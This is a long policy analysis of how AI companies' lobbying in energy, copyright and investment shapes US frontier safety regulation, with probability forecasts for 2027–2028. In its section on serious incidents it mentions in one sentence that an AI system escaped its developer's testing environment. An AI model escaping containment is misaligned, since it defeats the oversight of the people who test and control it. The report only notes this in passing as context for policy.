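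The companies avoided binding duties, and Trump got a safety agreement without signing a regulation. Advocates of safety rules got a public promise of outside audits, which they can now ask Congress to make compulsory. California's legislature had dropped an audit requirement a year earlier. Reports of the negotiations mention no concession on energy, copyright or chips. If Nvidia hoped its help would lead to an easier export policy, Commerce's November rule on remote access ended that hope within two months.

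## How influence in one field affects another

By early December 2026, the Justice Department had backed frontier developers on fair use and Congress had given them faster permits. But Congress had not passed the preemption law that most of them wanted, so success in one field does not automatically bring success in another. Influence in one field could affect another in five ways. Four help the company, which can reuse lobbyists and contacts it already pays for, combine several issues in one bill, call on allies it has helped, or benefit from officials' fear of losing its investment. The fifth hurts it, because people it has angered over copyright, electricity bills or privacy may join the campaign for safety regulation.

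### Staff and access already paid for

A lobbyist whom a company hires to work on an energy bill may, over several months, get to know the aides on the committee that handles it. If that committee later takes up a bill on AI audits, the company can reach the same aides at almost no extra cost, perhaps while they are still drafting it. The advantage disappears if a different committee or agency makes the decision, and it is worth little if the aides side with someone else.

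At the end of 2024, Microsoft paid the lobbying firm West Front Strategies $60,000 for one quarter, according to *Feeling the Elephant*, cainhillier's blog post on lobbying reports. One of the firm's three lobbyists had worked for Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and another had spent eight years with Mitch McConnell, then the Senate Republican leader. The three reported working on AI, cloud computing, privacy, government surveillance, antitrust and patents. One small contract therefore gave Microsoft contacts in both parties on all of those subjects.

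Many companies now have lobbying staff they could also use on safety regulation. Public Citizen counted 3,570 people who lobbied on AI, data centers or autonomous vehicles in 2025, or 26 percent of all federal lobbyists, up from 11 percent in 2022. The number who mentioned data centers rose from 68 to 406. Some of their contacts and expertise are too specialized to help with safety rules. For example, a consulting firm run by Richard Glick, a former chairman of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, represents the Data Center Coalition in discussions of the PJM grid's rules. Glick's knowledge can help connect a campus to the grid, but neither PJM nor the commission decides whether an AI model needs an audit.

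*Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman 2016) reports an experiment on whether political donations help donors get meetings about an unrelated issue. In the summer of 2013, CREDO Action, a liberal advocacy group, asked 191 House offices to meet some of its local members about a bill to ban a chemical. The representatives all belonged to one party, and none had cosponsored the bill. Everyone who would attend had given to political campaigns. Kalla and Broockman sorted the offices into groups of three similar ones. In each group, the email to one randomly chosen office described the visitors as donors, and the emails to the other two described them as constituents.

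| Who agreed to meet | Offices told "constituents" (127) | Offices told "donors" (64) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The representative | 2.4% | 7.8% |
| The representative or chief of staff | 2.4% | 12.5% |
| Any senior official | 5.5% | 18.8% |
| Anyone at all | 43.3% | 48.4% |

The emails did not suggest that the visitors had given to that representative or that their donations were related to the chemical. The offices were responding to money given for other reasons, and influence can carry over from one field to another only if offices do this. The percentages reflect few offers of a meeting with the representative or chief of staff, eight from the 64 "donor" offices and three from the other 127, but a gap that large would arise by chance less than 1 percent of the time.

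The experiment provides little evidence about effects on policy. Only nine representatives cosponsored the bill during the study, too few to detect an effect, and the rate was the same in both groups. A company like Google can also get meetings without mentioning donations, so it has less to gain from mentioning them than a dozen unknown constituents do.

*Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*, by Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez, reports another experiment, which used public records requests to cities in five states and found no advantage for donors. This result and the House experiment's may both be right, because cities must legally answer records requests, while representatives choose whom to meet. The House experiment is closer to what AI lobbyists do.

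Anthropic and OpenAI assign the same lobbyists to AI and to other subjects, so contacts made on energy or copyright could help them influence safety bills. However, no public document shows that such a contact changed the text of a safety bill.

### Lobbying resources and results

*Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009), the largest study of whether resources decide policy, found that they rarely do, which weakens the case that better access leads to better results. The study followed 98 issues before Congress and federal agencies. These were the issues that randomly chosen lobbyists had worked on most recently, so the sample was not limited to famous fights. The work covered 1999 through 2002 and included more than 300 interviews, according to AlterNet's *In-Depth Study Shows that the Primary Effect of Lobbyists Is to Block Change*.

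Sixty percent of the lobbying campaigns failed to change policy. Resources explained less than 5 percent of the difference between successful and failed campaigns, and the richer side won only about half the time. One reason is that rich and poor groups often work on the same side, so they win or lose together. Another is that opponents organize when a campaign starts to look dangerous. Existing law had the strongest effect on the outcome, and it usually stayed in place.

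That finding fits the 2025 moratorium, which failed in the Senate despite support from four of the country's richest companies. It should also discourage supporters of a federal safety law, who need to change the status quo. But the study measured changes in policy, so it could miss influence that had already shaped the laws companies were defending. The study also predates super PACs.

Campaign money raises a similar puzzle, since companies spend little on politics even though government decisions can be worth billions. Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder (2003), in *Why Is There So Little Money in Politics?*, found little relationship between contributions and legislators' votes after accounting for the views of legislators and their voters. They argued that most giving is a form of political participation, more like joining a cause than buying a law. Individuals gave most of the money,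 and contributions had not grown appreciably as a share of the economy in over 100 years.

AI donors look less like ordinary participants. Andreessen Horowitz and the Brockmans supplied nearly all the money for Leading the Future, a group with one policy goal. Kalla and Broockman also explain how a study of votes could miss the effect of money. Legislators may respond to the threat of future spending, even if the donor never spends the money. Leading the Future's remaining money could influence them this way, and no comparison of donations and votes would show it.

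### Several issues in one bill

If a preemption bill has too few supporters in the Senate to pass on its own, its sponsors can add a provision that other senators want more than they dislike preemption. A single vote then decides both, so each side gets what it wants at the same time. Exchanging political favors over time is riskier because, as Hall and Deardorff (2006) point out in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, either side can gain by backing out and no neutral party enforces the deal.

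An added provision can lose votes as well as gain them. In an invented example, 60 of 100 senators must agree before a preemption bill can reach a final vote. The sponsors first add faster approvals for power lines and data centers, then a charge that makes data centers pay for new lines.

| Group of senators | Size | Yes votes: preemption alone | Yes votes: with faster approvals | Yes votes: with approvals and the charge |
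| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Want preemption and like data centers | 45 | 45 | 45 | 43 |
| Want preemption but oppose data centers | 6 | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| Dislike preemption but badly want power lines | 14 | 0 | 14 | 14 |
| Oppose preemption whatever the bill adds | 35 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 51 | 59 | 61 |

Faster approvals gain the bill 14 senators and lose it six, leaving it one vote short of the 60 it needs. The charge wins back four of the six because their voters no longer expect to pay for the industry's power lines, but it loses two senators who think it is unfair to the companies. The bill then has 61 votes.

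Now suppose that Congress has passed the energy provisions in a separate law. The 14 senators have their power lines and no longer have a reason to accept preemption, so support falls back to 51. Preemption's supporters were in a similar position after the permitting act, although the actual number of senators who would have made such a trade is unknown.

Congress can also undo part of a deal after passing the bill that contains it. If the House passes the follow-up bill that could exempt many data centers from the permitting act's charges, senators will have a recent example of Congress weakening one half of a deal while keeping the other.

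Companies had strong reasons to try such trades. Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Hill Watch Live* (2026) describes preemption as a dominant subject of AI lobbying in 2025. Ted Cruz's compromise with Marsha Blackburn that year and the White House package of March 2026 both attempted a trade, but neither produced a law. The permitting act shows that Congress can combine the aims of oil companies, wind developers and unions in one bill. Its sponsors left preemption out, so the act is no evidence that AI developers could have added it and kept enough votes.

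### Allies who return a favor

A developer could support a utility's request for new power lines and later ask the utility to support preemption. The utility would agree only if it valued the relationship, had no strong view on AI rules, and was willing to use some of its influence in Congress. No contract would oblige it to help, and a company that sells electricity to developers might see no reason to oppose safety advocates.

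Developers and energy companies have enough contact for such favors to be possible. Several already work together in the AI Infrastructure Coalition. Public Citizen reports that the Data Center Coalition's members include OpenAI and Anthropic as well as the larger companies. But there is no public record of an energy company or construction union lobbying against model testing or audits because a developer had helped it.

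The closest example is the March 2026 letter in which four technology associations objected to the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic. Any of their members with federal contracts could have faced the same treatment, so the associations had their own reason to write.

Hall and Deardorff's theory suggests that such favors may be rare in Congress too. They argue that lobbyists mostly help legislators who already agree with them, by giving their overworked offices research, political information and labor. The theory explains why lobbyists spend so much time with their allies and so little with undecided members, and why political action committees give such small sums. Hall and Deardorff cite a careful study of the 1985 farm bill, which implied that farm groups had bought votes with only $180 in extra contributions. They doubt that any legislator sells a vote for so little.

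If lobbying helps legislators do more work without changing their views, a developer that helps a senator write an amendment on power lines gets more work done on power lines but doesn't change the senator's opinion of AI audits. The help could also free the senator's staff to work on a safety bill that the developer opposes. Sheldon Whitehouse and Martin Heinrich, the Democrats who sponsored the permitting act, wanted clean energy before the AI boom, and neither is known to have offered developers anything on AI rules in return for the industry's support.

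### Dependence on the industry's investment

Officials want jobs, tax revenue and growth, and companies decide where to invest. A governor may therefore avoid a rule that seems likely to drive investment away, even if no lobbyist asks. Political scientists call this structural power. It fails when officials don't believe a company would leave, or when the rule would not affect where the company builds. A state that regulates models sold to its residents can cover a developer whose data centers are elsewhere, so the developer could not avoid the law by moving a data center to Texas.

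*Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (Culpepper, 2021) describes corporate power as mutual dependence between governments and particular companies. Ireland built its economy around American technology companies and gave them favorable taxes, while the companies came to rely on Ireland to defend them in the European Union. Hungary treated German carmakers similarly. But Viktor Orbán's government also imposed punishing taxes on foreign banks, so a government that needs one kind of investment can still be hard on another. An American official could likewise welcome data centers and also support audits of the models that run in them.

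California provides some evidence for this route. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed Senate Bill 1047 in 2024, he noted that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in the state. A year later, when the companies were still important to California, he signed Senate Bill 53, which legislators had made easier for developers to accept. The state's dependence on the industry may have led to a weaker law, but it did not prevent one.

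Interviews give the route less support. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues conducted 17 interviews with congressional staff, academics and policy experts in January and February 2024. They did not contact anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose models. In 15 interviews, agenda-setting (shaping which problems and solutions officials consider) was named as an important form of influence. Direct advocacy came up in 13 and donations in four. Nobody mentioned companies' investment in legislators' districts. Most interviewees did not think companies had already captured American AI policy, though many worried about the amount of influence. The interviews took place before the AI super PACs and the largest data center projects, so the answers might be different now.

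Agenda-setting does carry over in one way, because a company can use the same argument in several fields. Interviewees reported that companies regularly warned officials that regulation would make the United States lose its race with China. In 2025, OpenAI made that argument for fair use, relief from state safety laws and more power plants. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) found a similar overlap in 100 news articles about the EU's AI Act negotiations and three international AI summits. Of the 249 cases it labeled corporate capture, the most common involved claims such as "regulation stifles innovation", followed by violations or disputed readings of antitrust, privacy, copyright and labor law. The articles came from moments when reporters were already watching the industry, and quoting an argument doesn't show that it worked. Congress heard the China argument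 on both power lines and state laws but acted only on power lines.

The government can also gain influence over safety when a company depends on it in another field. Anthropic made its safety promises of June 2026 while it needed the Commerce Department to lift export controls. This is the best evidence that power in another field, in this case the government's, has strengthened safety practice. Officials could use permits, chips or federal contracts to get similar promises from other companies, though such promises depend on the officials who extract them.

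### Opponents from other fields

When developers train on songs without paying, musicians have a reason to organize, hire lobbyists and find allies in Congress. They can then act quickly if an AI bill threatens another of their interests. Families worried about chatbots and residents angry about power bills can do the same. Companies can weaken this opposition by offering the groups an exemption, after which the groups may lose interest in the rest of the bill.

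The moratorium's defeat is the clearest case of politics in one field affecting another. Musicians and children's advocates, whose grievances came from other fields, helped defeat it and so protected state safety laws that most of them had no particular interest in. This is unsurprising, because Baumgartner and colleagues found that the losing campaigns they studied often lost to opponents who had organized in response.

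Blocking a bill is easier than passing one, however. Musicians, parents and safety advocates could all oppose the moratorium without agreeing on anything else. Passing a law on catastrophic risk would require these groups to push for audits and incident reports, which don't help songwriters or children who use chatbots. Some of them might oppose a bill that combined strict safety rules with preemption.

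Anger about data centers has carried over to AI safety even less. It divided the parties in Congress on data centers but, according to Newsweek's ratings, not on AI safety. Local opponents have given safety advocates a larger audience but have not yet helped pass a federal safety provision.

### Public attention and safety rules

Public attention affects all of these routes. *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (Culpepper, 2011) examines how France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands regulate hostile takeovers, in which an investor buys a company against its managers' wishes. The rules affect jobs and whole industries, but voters rarely notice them, so managers largely got the rules they wanted. They relied on their lobbying skills and legislators' deference to their expertise, and Culpepper concluded that campaign donations mattered much less. Executive pay, which makes headlines, was harder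 for managers to control. Culpepper writes that "business power goes down as political salience goes up", where salience means how much the public cares about an issue and follows it.

Mark Smith examined more than 2,000 issues on which the U.S. Chamber of Commerce took a position and found that the Chamber tended to lose unless the public agreed with it, according to American Affairs. Issues that unite all businesses are often the ones voters notice.

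Polls show broad support for AI rules. In a 2025 Gallup survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology policy group, 80 percent of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development. Only 9 percent preferred faster development with fewer rules. The Pew Research Center reported the same year that 58 percent were more worried that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, and 21 percent that it would go too far. Public Citizen cites years of similar results.

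But Culpepper's theory is about public attention, and these polls mostly measure agreement. People can tell a pollster they favor safety rules and never think about them when voting. The 2026 campaign is better evidence of attention. Candidates attacked each other over data centers and power bills, while American Mission's advertisement for Chris Gober didn't mention AI. So safety rules as a whole probably belong somewhere in the middle of Culpepper's scale, below data centers and child safety but well above takeover law.

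Few voters know the details of safety rules, such as who licenses an auditor or what penalty applies to a late incident report, and developers did best on these kinds of details in Senate Bill 53 and the RAISE Act. By contrast, the companies lost their fight for a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which was easy for the public to understand. Other explanations also fit, since a governor's veto is powerful whatever the public thinks.

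Attention can also change suddenly. Within days of the leak, Anthropic promised to revise its draft bill. Members of Congress had already seen the text in private, but the leak allowed more people to object.

Public attention also tends to divide companies. Culpepper describes how large British banks stopped defending their common interests once harsh reforms became certain after the financial crisis, and each fought over the terms that affected it most. Anthropic's endorsement of Senate Bill 53, while other developers resisted it, resembles that pattern. A legislator who has one major developer's support can point to it when the others call a bill unworkable.

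Agency rulemaking usually gets less attention than a bill, so it should suit companies with technical knowledge. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) tested part of that idea with 2,664 comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information. In comments of the same length, businesses cited less evidence than other commenters, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. The paper found little support for the view that public comments alone let industry control what regulators know. The data cover these comments but not private meetings or agencies' final decisions. Earlier research reviewed in the paper found that businesses had disproportionate influence on final rules, so companies may be persuading regulators by means other than citing more evidence.

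## Forecast for safety regulation, 2027–2028

A new Congress convenes on January 3, 2027, and sits for two years, and Donald Trump remains president until January 20, 2029. By December 31, 2028, four questions will have clear answers:

- Federal duties: will a federal law require frontier developers to act on severe risks, for example by testing models, reporting incidents or hiring outside auditors, with a penalty if they don't?
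- Federal override: will a federal law stop states from enforcing the main duties in the frontier safety laws of California, New York or Illinois?
- New state laws: will at least three more states enact frontier safety laws?
- Binding accord: will a federal law, regulation or contract rule oblige the companies that signed the White House accord to hire outside safety auditors, with a penalty if they don't?

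A law counts once it is enacted, even if its duties start later. A law that only required incident reports would also count, so a yes on federal duties would not mean the rules were strict.

The probabilities below are this report's own estimates, made in early December 2026. Each question has two estimates because it is uncertain how far influence spreads from one policy field to another. The first is for a scenario in which contacts, allies and investment from other fields strongly help developers get the safety policy they prefer. The second is for a scenario in which anger over power bills, copyright and privacy outweighs that help. The combined figure gives the second estimate 60 percent of the weight because opponents from other fields helped defeat the 2025 moratorium, while no public record shows a developer winning a safety concession through its work on energy or copyright.

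| Question | Strong carry-over | Backlash outweighs it | Combined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Federal duties | 23% | 30% | 27% |
| Federal override | 22% | 13% | 16% |
| New state laws | 40% | 70% | 58% |
| Binding accord | 17% | 26% | 23% |

Any of these could easily be ten points off. The exact digits are there so that readers can check the arithmetic.

### Base rates

Congress enacts roughly 2 percent of the bills its members introduce, although some of the others survive as parts of larger bills. AI bills have done no better. Members had introduced dozens of them by September 2026 (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). One bill in Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker*, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, became law on May 19, 2025. If members introduced 50 AI bills, one law is a rate of 2 percent. The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images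 of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires online platforms to remove the images on request. It puts no duties on the companies that train AI models.

A related bill, which would let victims of such images sue, had passed only the Senate as of August 2026, according to Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker*. Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* reports that Congress also passed some AI provisions in the annual defense bill that month, but they concerned how the military and intelligence agencies assess and use AI.

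The 2 percent rate is too low a starting point for federal duties, because any one of several bills could impose them and members introduce many bills they never expect to pass. Before considering the election, a reasonable starting point is 5 to 10 percent.

Two earlier efforts to regulate technology suggest different outcomes for federal AI safety rules. Bipartisan privacy bills failed in 2022 and 2024, partly because of disputes over preempting state laws. But in July 2025 Trump signed the GENIUS Act, which set binding rules for companies that issue stablecoins, digital tokens meant to hold a steady value against the dollar. Much of the crypto industry wanted that law because it made the product more respectable. Some AI developers say they want a federal standard, and they could accept binding rules in return for a similar benefit.

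States pass bills more often. The Future of Privacy Forum, a policy research group, found that 9.5 percent of state bills affecting private AI development or use passed in 2025, according to Pluribus News.

### Who will run the new Congress

Democrats will control both chambers of Congress. In a letter dated November 19, Sen. John Hickenlooper of Colorado wrote that the party could hold as many as 56 Senate seats (Sen. Hickenlooper's office, 2026). He asked the candidates for majority leader for a "day-one plan" on AI that would support outside evaluation of models and hold companies accountable. He also suggested they consider banning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors on their own.

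One candidate, Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, answered with a plan to require independent evaluation of the leading companies and make developers liable for the risks they create (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*). Van Hollen lost the majority leader election to Chuck Schumer on December 1, though both said afterward that they were ready to work together (ABC News, 2026, *Chuck Schumer elected Senate majority leader, staving off challenge from Van Hollen*). The plan therefore lacks the backing it would have had from Van Hollen as majority leader, but it still has supporters.

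House Democrats were working on their own framework, which they planned to give their leader, Hakeem Jeffries, by the end of the year, the Miami Herald reported. Democrats are also preparing bills on independent testing, consumer protection and company liability, according to a Reuters report relayed in EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026).

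When control of a chamber changes, the new majority's senior member on each committee usually becomes its chair, so Maria Cantwell of Washington would lead the Senate Commerce Committee and Frank Pallone of New Jersey the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Cantwell co-sponsored Marsha Blackburn's amendment that removed the 2025 moratorium, and Pallone attacked the House privacy bill for overriding California's law. Either could keep a preemption bill off the committee's schedule. Ted Cruz, who wrote the Senate version of the moratorium, would lose that power.

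Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reports that Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, proposes a House-Senate committee modeled on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy of 1946. The 1946 committee could write bills and send them to the House and Senate, which most joint committees cannot do. If Slotkin's committee had the same power, a safety bill would have to clear fewer committees. But existing committees rarely give up authority willingly.

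In the House, two Democrats and Republican Nathaniel Moran of Texas are starting an AI safety caucus. A caucus cannot write or block bills, so its main use is to find Republican votes. Moran came to AI through copyright and is a House sponsor of the TRAIN Act, the copyright bill on training records. He is helping to organize support for safety rules, as the backlash assumption would predict.

### The steps to a federal safety law

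For federal duties to become law, congressional leaders must bring a bill to the floor, both chambers must pass the same text, and Trump must sign it or Congress must override a veto. Each probability in the table is conditional on the earlier steps having happened, so multiplying the three gives the overall chance.

| Step | Strong carry-over | Backlash outweighs it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A binding safety bill reaches the floor of either chamber | 65% | 90% |
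| Both chambers pass the same text | 45% | 55% |
| Trump signs it, or Congress overrides a veto | 80% | 60% |
| All three | 23% | 30% |

Under strong carry-over, for example, the calculation is 0.65 × 0.45 × 0.80 = 0.234.

A floor vote is the most likely step because Democrats will control the schedule and have promised to act. Voters would support them. Newsweek cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 91 percent of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI. Developers with strong contacts could still persuade leaders to use the floor time for something else, or to keep negotiating until the 2028 campaign begins.

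Passing both chambers is much harder. A united Senate caucus of 56 would still need four Republicans to end debate. Josh Hawley of Missouri is a likely one, but the other three are harder to name. In September he and Democrat Richard Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Democrats could use the budget process to avoid the 60-vote threshold, but they could probably only fund a federal testing office that way, not require audits.

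Democrats also disagree among themselves. Bernie Sanders, who caucuses with them, wants to pause advanced AI, while George Whitesides of California, a founder of the House caucus, says doing nothing and banning AI are not the only options. A bill strict enough for Sanders would probably lose the four Republicans' support.

Whether Trump signs depends on what else is in the bill. Roll Call reported in September that he still opposed regulation, but the White House has asked Congress to preempt state AI laws, and Trump wants that enough to have signed an executive order on it. Democrats could accept preemption in exchange for the duties they want. He is therefore more likely to sign under strong carry-over, when the bill would probably contain preemption, than under a backlash, when Democrats would resist adding it. Overriding a veto would take the votes of at least 11 Republican senators.

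Strong carry-over therefore lowers the chance of a vote but raises the chance of a signature. These effects partly cancel out, so the overall probability changes by only seven points. The assumption would matter more for the content of the law. Developers with strong influence would be more likely to get self-certified auditors and lower penalties, as in the draft that Anthropic circulated.

Anthropic's stock market listing could help or hinder safety regulation. A listed company has to tell shareholders about regulations that could materially hurt its business. Its executives will want to avoid a rule that lets officials delay a release, because a delay could immediately lower the share price. Predictable annual audits would bother investors less. Legislators may also hesitate to pass a law that could cause losses in their voters' retirement accounts.

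The November sell-off could strengthen that worry. Technology shares lost $2.5 trillion in the days after the midterms, and *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) links the fall to the new political landscape. But Anthropic went public later that month, so the prospect of a Democratic Congress did not deter its investors.

### Override of state laws

If Congress overrides state safety laws, it will most likely do so in the same law that creates federal duties. Under strong carry-over, a law that creates duties would have about an 80 percent chance of including an override, and there is a further 3 percent chance that Congress would pass an override without duties. Since the chance of a law that creates duties is 0.234, the total chance of an override is 0.234 × 0.80 + 0.03, or 22 percent. Under a backlash, the 80 percent falls to 40 percent and the 3 percent to 1 percent,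 which gives a total of 13 percent.

Some Democrats will accept an override of state rules if the federal duties are strong enough. Scott Peters of California backed the July version of the FRONTIER Act because its uniform standards would replace what he called a fifty-state patchwork, according to Rep. Obernolte's office. LawAI opposed an earlier draft from the same two lead sponsors but wrote that a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be "an excellent first step". A law that displaces only the state rules it duplicates is therefore the most plausible compromise.

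The sponsors' positions have since diverged. Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act leaves stronger state laws in place. She released only a summary on November 19, with the full text still to come, according to Targeted News Service. Republican Steve Scalise told reporters that he supported preemption but would look to the Energy and Commerce Committee for AI legislation rather than to Jay Obernolte. Neither party's leaders are committed to the compromise that Trahan and Obernolte reached in July.

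A compromise on copyright could win some of the missing votes. Giella lists voluntary licensing and collective negotiation among the options facing the next Congress. If developers accepted a licensing system, senators from states with large music industries might tolerate an override they would otherwise oppose. The possibility of this trade accounts for much of the difference between the two estimates.

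### New state laws

California, New York and Illinois enacted frontier safety laws within about a year, starting in September 2025. At that pace, six more states would follow by the end of 2028. The pace may slow, because these three are large states with Democratic legislatures, and the next laws will have to come from states with less experience of technology policy or a stronger Republican party.

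The 9.5 percent passage rate gives another estimate. If each state bill had that chance independently, the probability of at least three laws would be about 30 percent with 20 bills, 55 percent with 30, and 75 percent with 40. But the rate covers many kinds of AI bill, and two laws in the same state would add only one state to the count. States also copy each other, so a few early laws would make others more likely.

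The estimate is 40 percent under strong carry-over, because governors might fear losing data center investment and Leading the Future still has about $20 million to spend. It is 70 percent under a backlash. In either case, legislators may hold back if they expect Congress to void their laws. Some legislatures, including Texas's, hold regular sessions only in odd-numbered years, so 2027 is their main opportunity.

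Newsweek reports that Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei has said he will advocate for strong guardrails at both state and federal levels. If Anthropic endorses state bills in 2027, as it endorsed California's Senate Bill 53, sponsors in other states can again cite a developer's support, but states will have one fewer ally if it concentrates on a federal law that overrides theirs.

### The accord

The companies that signed the White House accord will remain free to drop their commitments unless the government makes them legal requirements. A federal safety law could do this by requiring outside audits. A law passed under strong carry-over would have about a 55 percent chance of requiring them, and one passed under a backlash would have a 75 percent chance. Adding 4 percentage points in each case for the chance that a regulation or a condition in federal contracts requires audits instead, the overall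 probability of mandatory audits is 17 percent under strong carry-over (0.234 × 0.55 + 0.04) and 26 percent under a backlash (0.297 × 0.75 + 0.04).

Government contracts are the most likely way to require audits without Congress, because the government can refuse to buy from a company that does not hire an auditor. But the administration chose voluntary commitments in September 2026 and would need a reason to change its mind within two years, perhaps widespread missed deadlines. If the companies comply fully, the case for a law could weaken, even though the law would require what they already do.

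### What others expect

Several forecasts have appeared since September, most of them general. On September 16, McDaniel (2026) reported in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* that lawmakers were more willing to regulate but that regulation might not come quickly. After the election, Smith thought the midterms could bring a federal standard but would not end the patchwork of state laws. Smith's view is close to the estimates here.

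Newsweek quotes Nuala O'Connor, a technology governance expert who used to work for Walmart, who expects a lot of activity in the new Congress and advises AI leaders to anticipate "some congressional action on safety". It also quotes Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican who is leaving the House, who expects companies to shape any rules through lobbying and campaign money and wrote that Congress will never "bite the hand that feeds it". Massie's argument is strongest on the details of a bill, where the industry has done well before, and is less useful for explaining the defeat of the 2025 moratorium.

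### How a serious incident would change the forecast

If a frontier model contributed to an accident or attack that killed more than 50 people or caused more than $1 billion in damage, and investigators publicly established the link by early 2028, a safety bill would almost certainly reach the floor. Republicans would find it harder to oppose. With probabilities of 95 percent for a floor vote, 75 percent for passage and 80 percent for a signature, the chance of federal duties would rise from 27 to 57 percent. The chance of a binding accord would rise to about 50 percent, and the chance of three more state laws to about 80 percent. The chance of an override would rise less, to about 25 percent, because states could claim that the incident justified their laws.

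The 27 percent estimate already includes the possibility of such an incident. If the chance of one is 20 percent, which is little better than a guess, that possibility accounts for about 11 of the 27 points. Without an incident, the chance of federal duties would be about 20 percent.

Congress can act quickly after a scandal, as it did in financial regulation. Enron, an energy company that had hidden its debts, went bankrupt in December 2001. After a second large accounting scandal, at the telephone company WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act almost unanimously, and President George W. Bush signed it in July 2002. The act created the regulator that inspects the auditors of listed companies. But a large incident doesn't guarantee a law. In 2017 hackers stole the personal data of about 147 million people from the credit bureau Equifax, and the United States still has no general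 federal privacy law.

Smaller AI incidents have had limited effects. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors introduced it in the same week that an AI system escaped its developer's testing environment, and the House never voted on it. The government can also respond without Congress, as it did with Anthropic's models in June 2026. An emergency order of that kind could calm the public enough to delay a law. If a Chinese developer's model caused the incident, Congress might tighten export controls instead of regulating American companies.

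### Dates to watch

| Date | Event | How it should change the estimates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| December 8, 2026 | House vote on a bill that could exempt many data centers from the permitting act's charges | If it passes, lower the chance of an override, because Democrats will trust such trades less |
| December 31, 2026 | Accord companies due to hire auditors; House Democrats' framework due | Raise federal duties if the framework accepts a limited override; raise a binding accord if companies miss the deadline |
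| January 31, 2027 | Accord companies' minimum internal standards due | Raise a binding accord if the standards are weak |
| End of March 2027 | Anthropic's first annual report as a listed company due | Shows which rules the company considers most costly |
| July 2027 | Most state legislatures have finished their regular sessions | With no new frontier law, lower new state laws to about 35%; with two or more, raise it above 80% |
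| August 2027 | Congressional recess | If neither chamber has voted on a safety bill, lower federal duties to about 15% |
| December 2027 | Likely final negotiations on the annual defense bill | A bill that includes both duties and an override would raise both above 60% |
| November 7, 2028 | Presidential election | Leaves a few weeks for a final deal |

The defense bill is the most important of these because it can include provisions that would fail in a separate vote. In 2027 Democratic leaders will control the negotiations, but a president who wants preemption will still have to sign the bill.
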